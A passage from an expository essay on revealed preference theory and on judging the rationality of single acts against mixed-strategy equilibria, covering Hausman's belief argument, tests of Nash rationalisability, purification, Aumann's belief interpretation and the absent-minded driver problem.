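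Revealed preference also loses much of its appeal when it relies on hypothetical choices. Lehtinen quotes Hausman's complaint that economists who use them have abandoned the ideal of referring only to what they can observe. An experimenter could make the choices real by having Eve move first and telling Adam what she did. But Adam might then play Dove to repay her for playing Dove, even though he would have played Hawk if he hadn't known her move.

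Binmore's remedy is to describe outcomes in more detail, as with the diner's good and doubtful steaks. In an example from Amartya Sen, a guest takes an apple from a bowl of two but politely declines the only apple in a bowl. Under Binmore's remedy, "the last apple" becomes a separate outcome. Lehtinen replies that a theorist has to know about etiquette to choose this description, and that a theorist who may always redescribe the options can make any choices look consistent.

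Even consistent choices can also mislead an observer who looks at nothing else. In another of Lehtinen's examples, a traveller who loathes milk drinks two glasses at a dinner where refusing would be rude, and manages only one at the next. An observer who recorded only whether he drank milk would find his choices perfectly consistent and conclude that he likes it.

The most serious worry about a behavioural definition of rationality is that it might never count anyone as irrational. Binmore recognises this in the case of backward induction, which means working out a game from its last move to its first. He points out that any behaviour in a finite game where players see all earlier moves fits backward induction if the theorist can fill in the payoffs afterwards, so he does not apply a strict revealed preference approach there. Lehtinen asks why that approach should then be acceptable in the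 Prisoner's Dilemma. Nobody can play a Prisoner's Dilemma badly if playing Dove always shows that the game was something else.

### The argument from belief

Hausman (2000), in *Revealed preference, belief, and game theory*, argues that economists should abandon the notion of revealed preference. He thinks they were right to want testable theories but wrong to infer that they must avoid mentioning subjective states. His main argument is that choices depend on beliefs as well as preferences, so one can infer a preference from a choice only if one knows the chooser's beliefs.

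Any choices fit any preferences, given suitable beliefs. Berneman (2016), in *A Critique of Hausman's Interpretation of Revealed Preference Theory*, illustrates this with an investor who buys one stock rather than another. To explain the purchase, we need to know that she wants higher returns and that she expects this stock to provide them. She would make the same purchase if she wanted lower returns and expected this stock to provide those.

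The problem is acute in games, where what a player should do depends on what she expects others to do. Suppose an observer sees Row play Heads in the Heads and Tails game. With the payoffs given earlier, Row should play Heads if she thinks Column will play Heads with a probability above 1/3. But if Row is trying to lose, every payoff has the opposite sign, and she should play Heads if she thinks that probability is below 1/3. The observer therefore cannot tell whether Row wants to win or lose without knowing what she expects Column to do.

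Hausman grants that choices can reveal preferences if the observer takes beliefs as given. He says this does not help his opponents, because they hold that choices *define* preferences.

Berneman thinks he concedes too much. An investor might want higher returns, correctly believe that a soybean fund offers them, and still buy a different fund by mistake or on impulse. An observer who knew her beliefs would then wrongly infer that she wanted lower returns. If her purchase is instead taken to show what she really believed, nobody can know her beliefs before she chooses, so the observer can no longer take them as given.

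The best reply to Hausman is probably to infer beliefs and preferences together, as Binmore does, following the statistician Leonard Savage. Someone whose choices meet certain consistency conditions chooses as though maximising expected utility, with probabilities that represent their beliefs. An observer of enough choices could then work out both the utilities and the probabilities.

This works only if the value of a prize does not depend on the circumstances in which the agent receives it. Suppose someone bets small sums as though the probability of rain were 2/3. She may believe that it is, or she may think the probability is 1/2 and value a dollar twice as much when it rains. She would accept the same bets in both cases. Lehtinen quotes the economist Edi Karni, who concludes that revealed preference methods cannot test the usual assumption that utility does not depend on circumstances.

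### The revival of revealed preference

Several philosophers have recently defended revealed preference against these arguments. Beck (2024) replies to these defences in *The Specter of Revealed Preference Theory*, where he separates three meanings of the term: a research programme for deriving utility functions from choices, the claim that economists should use no evidence except choices, and the claim that preferences in economics are patterns of choice. Beck accepts the research programme, provided that economists may also use other evidence. He argues against the third claim, which he calls behaviourism.

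Johanna Thoma, who defends behaviourism, argues that it lets economists ignore what goes on inside an agent's head. They don't have to settle disputes in psychology, and their theory applies to agents who make decisions in very different ways. Beck replies that functionalists have the same advantages. A functionalist holds that a preference is whatever internal state plays a certain causal role, and doesn't have to say how the agent's brain or machinery produces that state.

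Thoma doubts that any mental state plays the right role. Her example is a woman who usually drinks coffee because she likes the taste, but drinks tea before an important meeting to keep calm. To represent her as consistent, an economist must say that she prefers coffee-on-a-day-without-a-meeting to tea-on-such-a-day. Her ordinary desires are much less detailed, and there is little evidence that people form such detailed attitudes before they choose. Beck answers that the preference could be the whole process that makes her choose coffee on some days and tea on others, even if she is unaware of much of it.

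Thoma anticipates this and objects that it explains nothing, because it only says that the woman chose coffee because of whatever made her choose coffee. Beck concedes that this is a shallow explanation of one choice, but thinks that preferences explain more when they cover many. Suppose an economist observes the woman only on days without meetings. A utility function that always ranks coffee above tea fits every observation, so it is a good summary of her choices, but it is false as a claim about what produces them because it implies that a meeting would make no difference.

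A behaviourist can say that her preferences include what she *would* choose before a meeting. This seems a fair answer, but it again relies on choices nobody has observed.

Thoma also answers the argument from belief, by allowing economists to refer to beliefs but not to motives. They should describe an agent's options as the agent believes them to be, and include a feature whenever believing in it would change the agent's choice. Beck objects that the features that change an agent's choices are the ones the agent cares about, so Thoma is still referring to motives. Thoma could reply that an economist can learn from choices that a feature matters without learning why. Even if she is right, the economist still needs to know what the agent believes, so Thoma's version does not let economists define rationality by behaviour alone.

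Beck's most persuasive case comes from the philosopher Francesco Guala. Tony and Vince both give nothing towards the neighbourhood's Christmas fair. Tony thinks nobody else will give, and is sorry that there will be no fair. Vince hates Christmas fairs and would give nothing regardless. They act alike but are playing different games, because only Tony would benefit from coordinating with his neighbours.

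A behaviourist can again point to what each would do if the neighbours started giving. Beck asks why Tony's regret should be evidence of what he would do, even before the neighbours start. The obvious explanation is that his regret shows what he wants, and what he wants affects what he does.

### Which records of play some game could explain

Economists have also asked whether there are any payoffs for which a group's recorded choices would be a Nash equilibrium. This question is more modest because it doesn't require finding the players' actual payoffs, and it resembles the one that GARP answers for budgets.

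As with budgets, the test is empty if universal indifference can explain any set of choices. Sprumont (2000), in *On the testable implications of collective choice theories*, requires the recorded choices to be all the equilibria, so universal indifference fits only if the players sometimes choose each combination of acts. He also assumes a very rich record, in which the observer sees what the players choose in the full game and in every smaller game made by removing acts from either player. This includes games in which one player has only one act, so the other faces a one-person decision of the kind Binmore asks about.

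Lee (2011), in *The Testable Implications of Zero-sum Games*, restates Sprumont's result for two players. Some preferences explain the record as pure-strategy equilibria exactly when it meets two conditions:

- **Contraction.** If the players choose a pair of acts in one game, they also choose it in any smaller game that still contains it. In addition, if only one player has a choice and the smaller game still contains a pair chosen in the larger one, every pair chosen in the smaller game is also chosen in the larger.
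- **Expansion.** If the players choose a pair of acts in each of two games, they also choose it in the game that combines the acts available in both.

The hypothesis of equilibrium play can fail. Suppose Adam and Eve both play Hawk when each can play Hawk or Dove, but Adam plays only Dove when Hawk is Eve's only option. This violates contraction, and no payoffs can explain it.

Sprumont proves that if two players make a single choice in each game and some preferences explain their record as equilibria, other preferences explain it as cooperation. Under these other preferences, the players always choose an outcome that could not be made better for one player without being made worse for the other. A record that passes the test for equilibrium therefore does not by itself show whether the players were acting separately or together.

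Lee adds a test for zero-sum games, in which the players are in direct competition. The record must also be interchangeable, meaning that if the players choose both (Up, Left) and (Down, Right) in the same game, they must also choose (Up, Right) and (Down, Left).

To see why, suppose (Up, Left) and (Down, Right) are both equilibria. The player who chooses between Up and Down must like (Up, Left) at least as much as (Down, Left), and (Down, Right) at least as much as (Up, Right). The other player must like (Down, Right) at least as much as (Down, Left), and (Up, Left) at least as much as (Up, Right). In a zero-sum game, the first player's preferences are the reverse of these. That gives the first player a chain:

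(Up, Left) ≥ (Down, Left) ≥ (Down, Right) ≥ (Up, Right) ≥ (Up, Left).

The chain ends where it began, so all four outcomes are equally good and all four are equilibria. If two people coordinate on (Up, Left) or (Down, Right) but never choose the other pairs, an observer who knows none of the payoffs can tell that they are not in direct competition. Lee proves that interchangeability is the only condition that must be added to Sprumont's.

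Observers can rule out much less when the record is less complete. Barman, Bhaskar and colleagues (2018), in *The Empirical Implications of Rank in Bimatrix Games*, consider experiments in which any two of the games are either separate or nested, as when an experimenter adds new acts one at a time. If the players make a single, consistent choice in each game, some zero-sum game always explains the record, so such an experiment could never show that the players had anything to gain from cooperating.

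### When the mixed strategies are the data

Sprumont's conditions concern pure strategies, and the Heads and Tails game has no pure equilibrium. Row matches Column's act when Column has only one available, and Column plays the opposite of Row's act when Row has only one. If both players have both acts available and both play Heads, the contraction condition requires them to do the same when Row has only Heads, but Column then plays Tails. The other three pairs of acts fail in the same way, so two perfectly rational players would fail the test whatever they did.

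Some researchers avoid this problem by treating the mixed strategies themselves as the observations. Demuynck and Lauwers (2005), in *Nash rationalizability of collective choice over lotteries*, give an example in which player 1 may choose any mixture of Up and Down, while player 2's probability of Left has to lie within certain limits:

| Permitted probability of Left | Player 2's choice | Player 1's probability of Up |
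|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.35 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| 0.4 to 0.45 | 0.42 | 0.4 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

They conclude that no expected-utility maximisers in equilibrium would produce this record. Player 1 mixes when the probability of Left is 0.3 and again when it is 0.42, so she must be indifferent between Up and Down both times. The difference between their expected payoffs changes at a constant rate with the probability. Since it is zero at two points, it is zero everywhere, and she is always indifferent. But then all her strategies would be equilibria in the third case, and the record contains only one.

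In *On the Existence of Low-Rank Explanations for Mixed Strategy Behavior* (2013), Barman, Bhaskar and colleagues give a general test that uses linear programming. The test searches for payoffs that make all the acts in a player's support equally good replies to the opponent's mixture, and every other act worse by at least δ. The observed mixtures are rationalisable exactly when δ can be positive.

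Suppose the record consists of one observation from the Heads and Tails game, in which both players play Heads with probability 1/3. The only condition on Row's payoffs is that Row must gain twice as much by matching when Column plays Heads as by matching when Column plays Tails. The real payoffs meet this condition, since the gains are 4 and 2. Payoffs of zero throughout also meet it, because Row plays both acts with positive probability, so neither has to be worse than the other.

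This condition depends on Column's probabilities and on which actions Row plays with positive probability, but not on Row's own probability of 1/3. If Row had played Heads nine times in ten, the same payoffs for Row would still explain Row's behaviour, but the observer would have to change Column's payoffs to explain why Column kept mixing. A player's exact probabilities are therefore evidence about the opponent's payoffs, not the player's own.

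A few observed mixed strategies, like two purchases from budgets, are poor evidence of rationality because they are easy to explain. Barman and colleagues prove that some game rationalises any set of observations in which no player's observed mixture is a weighted sum of that player's others. This condition can hold only if there are no more observations than acts, but in that case a tiny adjustment to the probabilities is enough to make it hold.

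These tests all require the observer to know the probabilities exactly. Barman and colleagues justify this by saying that an observer can infer a distribution from repeated observation of single acts, and they leave samples of single acts for later work. This inference works only if the player keeps using the same strategy. An observer who sees only one act does not have the probabilities needed to apply the tests.

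## One act compared with the modeller's mixed strategy

When Row plays the Heads and Tails game once, an observer sees either Heads or Tails, but the modeller may have chosen Row's equilibrium strategy of playing Heads with probability 1/3. The modeller's short definition of rationality leaves out details needed to decide whether Row counts as rational in this case.

### What the modeller knows and may choose

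The modeller has to know all of the agent's preferences, not only the obvious ones. Swistak (2015), in *Some Problems with Judging Rationality*, describes a bargaining game that he gives his students. Mary proposes how to divide $100 million between her university and Stan's, in whole millions. If Stan refuses, he proposes a division of $90 million, and if Mary refuses that, both get nothing.

Knowing that Mary and Stan each want as much money as possible for their own university doesn't settle what they do when their own share is the same either way. If each also wants the other to get less, Mary should offer Stan 90. She would refuse an offer of nothing in the second round, so Stan would have to give her 1 and keep 89. But he would turn down 89 in the first round, because refusing cuts her share from 11 to 1. If each wants the other to get more, Mary should still offer 90, because she would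 accept an offer of nothing in the second round, so Stan could get 90 by waiting.

Most of Swistak's students predict a much more equal split. He argues that people's departures from the equilibrium do not by themselves show irrationality, because the equilibrium depends on the preferences the theorist assumes people have.

The modeller must also have no more information than the agent. A modeller who knew which side Column had chosen would always match it, and Row would then count as irrational whenever she guessed wrong.

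Row's expectations about Column matter too. If she thinks he is equally likely to play Heads or Tails, she expects 1 from Heads and 0 from Tails, so the modeller should choose Heads. If she thinks he will play Heads with probability 1/3, all her strategies have the same expected payoff, and expected utility gives the modeller no reason to prefer any of them. To select the mixture, the modeller needs a further rule, such as choosing the strategy with the highest security level or the one that belongs to an equilibrium. Both rules recommend playing Heads with probability 1/3, and we assume from here on that the modeller follows one of them.

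In *Fictitious Play and the Interpretation of Mixed Strategy Equilibria*, Hendon, Jacobsen and Sloth (1992) raise the objection that Row may have no way to randomise. They add that if players do have a random device, theorists should include its use among the pure strategies from the start. In *Correlated Equilibrium as an Expression of Bayesian Rationality*, Aumann (1987) likewise treats a player's irrevocable commitment to a mixture, made before she knows the outcome, as an act in its own right. More often, the device only helps her decide, and she knows which act she is taking by the time she takes it.

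Without a random device, an idealised modeller may be impossible. Gibbard (1992), in *Weakly Self-Ratifying Strategies*, imagines two robots playing ampeh, a Ghanaian girls' game in which each player jumps and lands on one foot. One robot tries to land on the same foot as the other, and the other tries to avoid this. Neither can randomise, and each can read the other's program. They can't both predict each other in time, because then both would succeed, which is impossible. So at least one is too weak a reasoner to predict the other in time. A more powerful program could predict both, and Gibbard concludes that for every program there is a more powerful one. A modeller that chose without error for any player, whatever the opponent's program, would have to be the most powerful program, and if Gibbard is right, there is no such program.

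### Similar definitions

Artificial intelligence researchers use a definition much like the modeller's. Lloyd and Sears, in *An Architecture for Rational Agents*, quote a textbook definition in which a rational agent should respond to each possible sequence of percepts, or inputs from its surroundings, by selecting an action expected to maximise its performance measure, given those inputs and its built-in knowledge. *CS 3243* (2005), a set of lecture slides for an AI course, adds that acting rationally need not involve thinking, and gives the blinking reflex as an example.

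This is also a behavioural definition, but it judges each action by its expected performance, so if two actions are equally good, either is rational. Randomising is harder to fit in because Lloyd and Sears treat an agent as a function from percepts to actions, and a function gives one action for each input. An agent that tosses a coin fits this description only if the result of the toss counts as one of its percepts.

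In *Models of Strategic Reasoning*, Pacuit quotes a related distinction that Herbert Simon drew in 1976. Behaviour is substantively rational if it is appropriate to the agent's goals under the given conditions, and procedurally rational if it results from appropriate deliberation. The modeller's definition concerns substantive rationality. Simon says that, once the goals are given, the environment entirely determines what is substantively rational, but in the Heads and Tails game it doesn't determine a single act.

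### Four versions of the definition

Consider three people who take Row's part. Wanda spins a wheel that tells her to play Heads a third of the time, and she obeys it. Hetty always plays Heads. Cleo plays Heads, Tails, Tails in a repeating cycle. An observer who accepts the modeller's definition could judge them in at least four ways:

| | Wanda (wheel) | Hetty (always Heads) | Cleo (cycle) |
|---|---|---|---|
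| **Her act must equal the modeller's strategy** | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| **Her act must be in the strategy's support** | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| **Her disposition must equal the strategy** | Passes | Fails | Fails |
| **Her long-run frequencies must match it** | Passes | Fails | Passes |

Taken literally, the definition requires the act to equal the modeller's choice. Nobody can pass, because neither Heads nor Tails is a probability distribution. Even Wanda fails, although she does exactly what the modeller recommends, so the definition can't mean this. Counting spinning the wheel as her act, as Aumann suggests for commitments, would help, but then the observer must see the wheel and know how Wanda has set it.

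A more lenient observer requires only that the act be in the support of the modeller's strategy. Everyone meets this requirement here, since the support contains both Heads and Tails. But if Row could also pass and receive 0, anyone who passed would violate it, because she could expect 1/3 from Heads or Tails.

But if passing paid exactly 1/3, it would be as good as the mixture, both on average and as a guarantee, and a Row who passed would still fail if the modeller chose the mixture. It would be fairer to ask whether her act is one of the best available against Column's strategy. Hetty meets this requirement too, but she lacks Wanda's protection against a Column who knows her strategy.

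To distinguish Wanda from Hetty, the observer has to judge the disposition behind the act, but one act does not reveal it, since both women may play Heads. Suppose an observer thinks a player is equally likely to be Wanda or Hetty, and then sees her play Heads. Hetty was certain to do this and Wanda had only a 1/3 chance of doing it, so the observer should now think that the player is Hetty with probability 3/4. More generally, one act can never be better evidence for a mixed strategy than for the pure strategy of always taking that act, because the pure strategy makes the act certain.

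The remaining version compares the modeller's probabilities with frequencies over many games. Hetty now fails, and Wanda's share of Heads will almost certainly be close to a third. Cleo's share is exactly a third after every complete cycle, but a Column who noticed her pattern could mismatch her every time, leaving her with −1 in each game. A player can therefore match the modeller's frequencies without having the security of the modeller's strategy. This version also cannot be used to judge someone who plays only once.

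### Why the mixture does not exclude its rivals

Gibbard's account of mixed equilibria helps to explain why it is hard to say what is wrong with simply playing Heads, even if the support version seems too lenient in allowing it. He calls a strategy self-ratifying if someone who knows that she is adopting it would rationally think that no other strategy offers better prospects. Suppose Row is sure that Column has anticipated her strategy and will reply to it as well as he can. If she plays Heads with any probability other than 1/3, he has a single best reply, and she would do better to match it for certain. If they both play Heads with probability 1/3, her strategy is as good as any other.

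The mixture is the only self-ratifying strategy, but only weakly, because Row does not think it is better than playing Heads. In Gibbard's words, it "recommends itself, but it recommends alternative strategies too". He finds this strange and admits he doesn't know how to resolve it.

Column's expectations don't depend on what Row now does, so she can't reasonably think, "If I were to play Heads, Column would expect me to." Gibbard shows that objecting to Heads because Column would respond with Tails confuses this claim with "If I am going to play Heads, Column expects me to." Row can reasonably think that second claim before she has worked out what is rational.

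In his analogy, a man has won prizes of $58 and $67, but will receive the money only if he picks the correct total from a list. The man is good at arithmetic, so he can reason that if he is going to conclude that the total is $130, then it is $130. But he can't make the total $130 by ticking $130.

The argument from Column's response therefore rules out a theory, known to both players, on which Row should play Heads for certain, but it doesn't show that a particular Row who plays Heads is mistaken. The modeller's definition uses the best general recommendation as a standard for individual acts, so this distinction is central to it.

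Gibbard was replying to the philosopher Edward McClennen, who thought that such difficulties arise because the opponent is another rational agent. Gibbard traces them to a more general cause, that an agent's strategy can be evidence about facts her act can't affect. He imagines a gene that makes people reckless about smoking and is the only reason smoking gives anyone cancer. The higher the probability with which someone decides to smoke, the more likely she is to have the gene.

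Suppose that smoking is worth 1 to her and cancer is worth −10, that smoking always causes cancer in people with the gene, and that her chance of having the gene equals her probability of smoking. If she is certain to smoke, she has the gene, and smoking is worth −9. If she is certain to abstain, she doesn't have it, and smoking would have been worth 1. Smoking and abstaining are equally good only if she smokes with probability 1/10. This mixture is again the only self-ratifying strategy, though only weakly so. An observer can therefore face the same gap between act and mixture even when the agent has no opponent.

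### Whether players choose lotteries

The disposition version assumes that a rational Row chooses a probability and then acts on it. Rubinstein disputes the usual view that strategies are plans of action, and mixed strategies are one of his main examples. He endorses the view that an equilibrium strategy describes both a player's plan and the considerations that make it optimal. If he is right, someone who knew Row's exact probabilities would still know only part of her strategy. Under a definition that refers only to behaviour, we could not compare the rest of her strategy with the modeller's.

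Osborne and Rubinstein (2001), in *Lecture 14*, accept that people sometimes randomise, as when poker players bluff, governments audit taxpayers or shops offer discounts at random. But people usually do this to influence what others do. A tax authority wants taxpayers to know how often it audits, and it isn't indifferent between a high rate and a low one, but Row is indifferent between all her strategies when Column plays his part of the equilibrium. Osborne and Rubinstein also doubt that children playing a finger-counting version of Matching Pennies choose at random. Each child is more probably guessing what the other will do or trying to mislead the other.

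Hendon and colleagues point out that some probabilities are difficult to produce in practice, and the effort could make a pure strategy more attractive. When Column plays the equilibrium strategy, even a tiny effort is enough. If spinning the wheel lowers Wanda's payoff by 0.01, she would do better on average to skip the spin and play Heads.

Zollman (2020), in *On the normative status of mixed strategies*, defines a mixed strategy as a choice to be less certain about one's own act than one could be. His example is Julie, who doesn't yet know what she will order for lunch tomorrow. She has not adopted a mixed strategy, because she is uncertain only because she has not finished deliberating. If she were still uncertain after deliberating, she would have adopted one. An outsider watching her order could not tell which was the case. This suggests that the disposition version is not purely behavioural,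 because it depends on what the agent knows about her own act when she has finished deliberating.

Zollman also points out that an expected-utility maximiser who tosses a coin cannot regret the result, since she was indifferent between the options before the toss. When Wanda's wheel stops at Heads, she is as content to play Heads as she was to spin. But for the same reason, she would be equally content to ignore the wheel and play Tails. Expected utility theory therefore does not require her to carry out the strategy that the modeller chose.

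### Purification

If each player has a private reason to favour one act, the modeller may not need a mixture. In 1973 John Harsanyi considered games in which each player's payoffs vary slightly and independently, and only that player knows the variation. As Aumann explains, these games have equilibria in pure strategies that correspond to the mixed equilibria of the same game without the variations. No player randomises, but each player's choice seems random to the others because they don't know that player's exact payoffs. Game theorists call this result purification.

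The result is easy to derive for the Heads and Tails game. Suppose Row receives a bonus *a* whenever she plays Heads, perhaps because she likes the picture on that side of the coin. The bonus is equally likely to be anywhere between −*A* and *A*, and only she knows its value. Column receives a similar bonus *b* for playing Heads, which only he knows. Let *p* be the probability that Row plays Heads, as seen by someone who doesn't know her bonus, and let *q* be the corresponding probability for Column.

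Row expects 4*q* − 1 + *a* from Heads and 1 − 2*q* from Tails, so she plays Heads if *a* is above 2 − 6*q*. Column expects 1 − 4*p* + *b* from Heads and 2*p* − 1 from Tails, so he plays Heads if *b* is above 6*p* − 2. A bonus exceeds a threshold *c* with probability (*A* − *c*)/2*A*, provided that *c* lies between −*A* and *A*. Substituting the two thresholds and rearranging gives:

- *A*(*p* − 1/2) = 3*q* − 1
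- *A*(*q* − 1/2) = 1 − 3*p*

As *A* shrinks towards zero, so do the left-hand sides, which means that *p* and *q* both approach 1/3. These are the solutions for three sizes of bonus:

| Largest possible bonus (*A*) | Probability that Row plays Heads | Probability that Column plays Heads |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.400 | 0.300 |
| 0.1 | 0.339 | 0.328 |
| 0.01 | 0.334 | 0.333 |

When *A* is 1, Row plays Heads if her bonus is above 0.2 and Tails if it is below. With a bonus of 0.5, for example, she expects 0.7 from Heads and 0.4 from Tails. A modeller who knew her bonus would choose Heads for certain, so even the literal version of the definition works. If her bonus were 0.1, playing Heads would be a mistake and would lower her expected payoff by 0.1.

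But an observer who doesn't know Row's bonus can't detect this mistake. If the observer infers the bonus from her act, by assuming that anyone who plays Heads has a bonus above 0.2, then no act would ever count as irrational. Purification removes the mixture from the modeller's choice by relying on facts about payoffs that only the player knows. When the bonuses are small, these facts must also be very precise. With *A* at 0.01, the modeller's choice depends on whether Row's bonus is above or below about 0.003, in a game where she can win 3.

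Osborne and Rubinstein criticise a related proposal, in which players act on private information that does not affect their payoffs, such as what a manager had for breakfast. They object that people usually have reasons for what they do deliberately, and that theorists who apply mixed equilibria rarely say what the private information is. They also object that a change in the price of eggs could change the manager's diet, and therefore how often he takes each decision.

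Harsanyi's players do have reasons, but when those reasons are small, their behaviour is similarly fragile. Suppose *A* is 0.1 and all of Row's possible bonuses then rise by 0.05. Row will play Heads about 59% of the time instead of 34% until Column notices.

### Mixtures as other people's beliefs

Aumann thinks that even the small bonuses are unnecessary. In Matching Pennies, he says, each player knows what he will do, but assigns a probability of one half to each of the other's acts. A player's mixed strategy describes what the other player believes about him. Aumann prefers this interpretation partly because he finds it hard to accept that serious people would base important decisions on a coin toss.

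Aumann and Brandenburger (1995), in *Epistemic Conditions for Nash Equilibrium*, show that such beliefs form an equilibrium in a two-player game if each player knows the payoffs, knows that the other is rational, and knows what the other believes. "Rational" here means maximising expected payoff given one's beliefs.

The Heads and Tails game illustrates their reasoning. Column believes that Row will play Heads with probability *p*, and Row believes that Column will play Heads with probability *q*. If *p* is between 0 and 1, Column thinks that Row might play either. He knows Row's beliefs and knows that she is rational, so Heads and Tails must be equally good for her, which requires *q* = 1/3. Row therefore thinks that Column might play either too, and the same reasoning gives *p* = 1/3.

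Column can't be certain of Row's act. If he were certain that she would play Heads, she would have to think that he might play Heads too, because otherwise Heads would not be a rational choice for her. But she knows that a rational Column who was certain of this would play Tails. Certainty that she would play Tails leads to a similar contradiction.

On this interpretation, Row doesn't need to randomise, or even be able to. In Gibbard's example, Dick doesn't know whether he is facing a Jane who will do one thing or a Jane who will do another. The equilibrium requires only that Dick and Jane each assign the right probabilities to the other's possible acts. Gibbard admits that he can't work this out in a fully satisfactory way, but he likes that it no longer requires Jane to choose one particular mixture of acts that she considers equally good. A correct theory of rationality might allow any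 mixture, including doing either act for certain.

If this is right, the original comparison was misconceived, because the probability of 1/3 that Row plays Heads is Column's belief, not a strategy that a modeller could choose for Row. The observer should instead ask whether Row's act is a best reply to her own beliefs. Aumann calls a player who meets this condition "Bayes rational".

By this standard, only one of Row's two acts is rational unless she believes that Column will play Heads with a probability of exactly 1/3. In equilibrium she does believe this, so either act is rational. Osborne and Rubinstein therefore criticise the belief interpretation for predicting very little. Under it, we can predict only that players will choose best replies to their equilibrium beliefs, and those replies may include acts to which the equilibrium strategy assigns zero probability.

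The standard also requires the observer to know what Row believes, so it is still open to Hausman's argument that choices reveal preferences only to someone who knows the chooser's beliefs. And it allows the players' beliefs to be incompatible. Suppose Row is certain that Column will play Heads, and Column is certain that Row will play Tails. Both then play Heads. Row expects to win 3 and Column expects to win 1, although one player's gain is always the other's loss. Column is Bayes rational even though he loses 3.

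To exclude such cases, Aumann assumes a common prior, which means that the players would agree on all probabilities if they had the same information. He proves that if it is also common knowledge that everyone is Bayes rational, their acts follow a correlated equilibrium, a generalisation of Nash equilibrium in which players may act on related signals. In the Heads and Tails game, this leaves only the usual probabilities, so before seeing Row play, an outside observer who shared the prior would expect her to choose Heads with probability 1/3. Whichever she chooses, her act cannot show that this expectation was wrong.

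Aumann and Brandenburger's work also differs from the modeller's definition in that they say their framework describes what players do and believe, without suggesting what they should do. It can also represent a player who actually randomises, by treating each possible result of her spin as a separate type of player who takes one act for certain. An observer of Wanda's acts could therefore describe her either as randomising or as making definite choices that other people cannot predict.

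Hendon and colleagues suggest one way definite choices could produce the right probabilities. Before playing, each player starts with a theory about how both will play and works out the best replies to it. She then adjusts the theory by averaging it with those replies, and repeats this until she has to act. If both players in the Heads and Tails game start from equal probabilities, Row's best reply is Heads at the first step, Tails at the next five, and Heads again at the seventh.

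In the long run, Heads is the best reply at a third of the steps. An observer who doesn't know when Row stopped thinking should therefore expect Heads with probability about 1/3, although nothing in Row's reasoning is random. Whether she reasoned correctly is a matter of what Simon calls procedural rationality, and the observer can't judge that without knowing which step she had reached.

### The risk of being found out

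Aumann's account leaves out the original reason for mixing, which was to conceal one's choice from an opponent. *Reinterpreting Mixed Strategy Equilibria*, by Reny and Robson, combines this reason with his account. Each player assigns some probability to her opponent finding out her mixed strategy, but not the action it selects, and only she knows this probability.

Row's strategies are no longer tied if she suspects, even slightly, that Column knows which one she is using. Suppose Column normally plays Heads a third of the time, but Row thinks there is a 10% chance that he has found out her strategy and will respond as well as he can. Her expected payoff from always playing Heads is then 0.9 × 1/3 + 0.1 × (−1) = 0.2, while Wanda's wheel gives her 1/3 whether or not he has found out. The wheel is strictly better than any other strategy for every probability of discovery above zero.

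Reny and Robson prove more generally that, except in unusual cases, a mixed equilibrium of a two-player game can be approximated by an equilibrium in which almost every player has a strict reason for her choice. They interpret a player's equilibrium probabilities as partly deliberate randomising and partly her opponent's uncertainty about which mixture she will use. They also show that some deliberate randomising occurs whenever the best replies in the support form a cycle. The best replies in the Heads and Tails game form a cycle because one player always wants to switch.

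This gives the disposition version a justification it otherwise lacks, because a Row who fears discovery has a positive reason to adopt the modeller's mixture. But whether her strategy is rational now depends on her private estimate of the risk. Wanda's strategy is the only rational one if Row thinks Column may have found her out, but Hetty's is just as good if Row is certain he hasn't. An observer who sees Wanda and Hetty each play Heads once sees identical behaviour.

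## Decision problems in which randomising is strictly better

Row has a strict reason to randomise if Column might find out her strategy. Many decision theorists hold that without such an opponent, no one has a strict reason to randomise. If they are right, an idealised modeller can always choose a pure strategy for an agent acting alone, and the mismatch between a mixture and a realised act arises only in games. But their argument holds only under assumptions that some fairly ordinary problems violate.

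### The Bayesian argument

Icard (2019), in *Why Be Random?*, imagines a motorist approaching a stop sign at an empty junction. She would like to drive through, but a patrol officer may be watching. Could it make sense for her to toss a coin to decide whether to stop?

Suppose that she loses 1.1 in time, petrol and brake wear by stopping, that the fine is 20, and that she puts the chance of an officer being there at one in ten. Her expected loss from driving through is 2, so she should stop. If she tosses a fair coin, her expected loss is 1.55, the average of 1.1 and 2. A biased coin gives a different weighted average of the same two numbers, which cannot be below 1.1.

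The same is true of any choice that an agent makes by expected utility. As in a game, a mixture is worth the weighted average of the acts in it, and an average can't exceed the largest value in it, so some pure act is always at least as good. The argument also works for any convex way of valuing options, meaning one that never values a mixture above the average of its parts. Anyone who thinks that randomising is strictly better must therefore value options in a non-convex way.

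The argument assumes that the agent has one definite probability for each way the world might be, and that these probabilities don't depend on which option she picks or whether she uses a coin to pick it. It also assumes, less obviously, that she can carry out any pure plan, however much she would have to remember.

Icard thinks many of the usual arguments for randomising depend on the agent lacking time or information. A footballer taking a penalty can't carefully estimate the probability that the goalkeeper will dive left, and choosing a side at random at least gives him an even chance of kicking to the side the goalkeeper leaves open. The physicist E. T. Jaynes concluded that for any randomised method, there is a non-random one that works better but takes more thought. According to Icard, this is false for an agent with limited memory, even if thinking takes no time or effort.

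### The absent-minded driver

The best-known example comes from Piccione and Rubinstein's *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall* (1997). A man is planning his drive home along a highway with two exits. The first exit leads to a disastrous area, with a payoff of 0, and the second leads home, with a payoff of 4. If he passes both, he spends the night in a motel, with a payoff of 1. The exits look the same to him, and when he reaches one he can't remember whether he has already passed the other.

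His plan must therefore treat both intersections alike. No pure plan takes him home, because if he plans to exit, he exits at the first intersection and gets 0, and if he plans to continue, he ends up at the motel and gets 1.

Now let him use a random device at each intersection, so that he continues with probability *p* each time. He gets home with probability *p*(1 − *p*) and reaches the motel with probability *p*². His expected payoff is

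4*p*(1 − *p*) + *p*² = 4*p* − 3*p*².

A fair coin gives him an expected payoff of 1.25, which is better than 1. The best probability is *p* = 2/3, which gives him 4/3. He then exits too early on a third of his trips, gets home on two-ninths and sleeps at the motel on four-ninths.

He has to randomise afresh at each intersection. If he tosses a coin once in the bar and follows the result all night, he will either exit at the first intersection or pass both, so his expected payoff is at most 1. Only the single toss in the bar is a mixed strategy, because it is a probability distribution over pure plans. Game theorists call the fresh tosses a behavioural strategy, a term unrelated to behavioural definitions of rationality. The distinction usually doesn't matter. Harold Kuhn proved that if an agent never forgets what she has known and done, then for every behavioural strategy there is a mixed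 strategy that gives each outcome the same probability as the behavioural strategy does.

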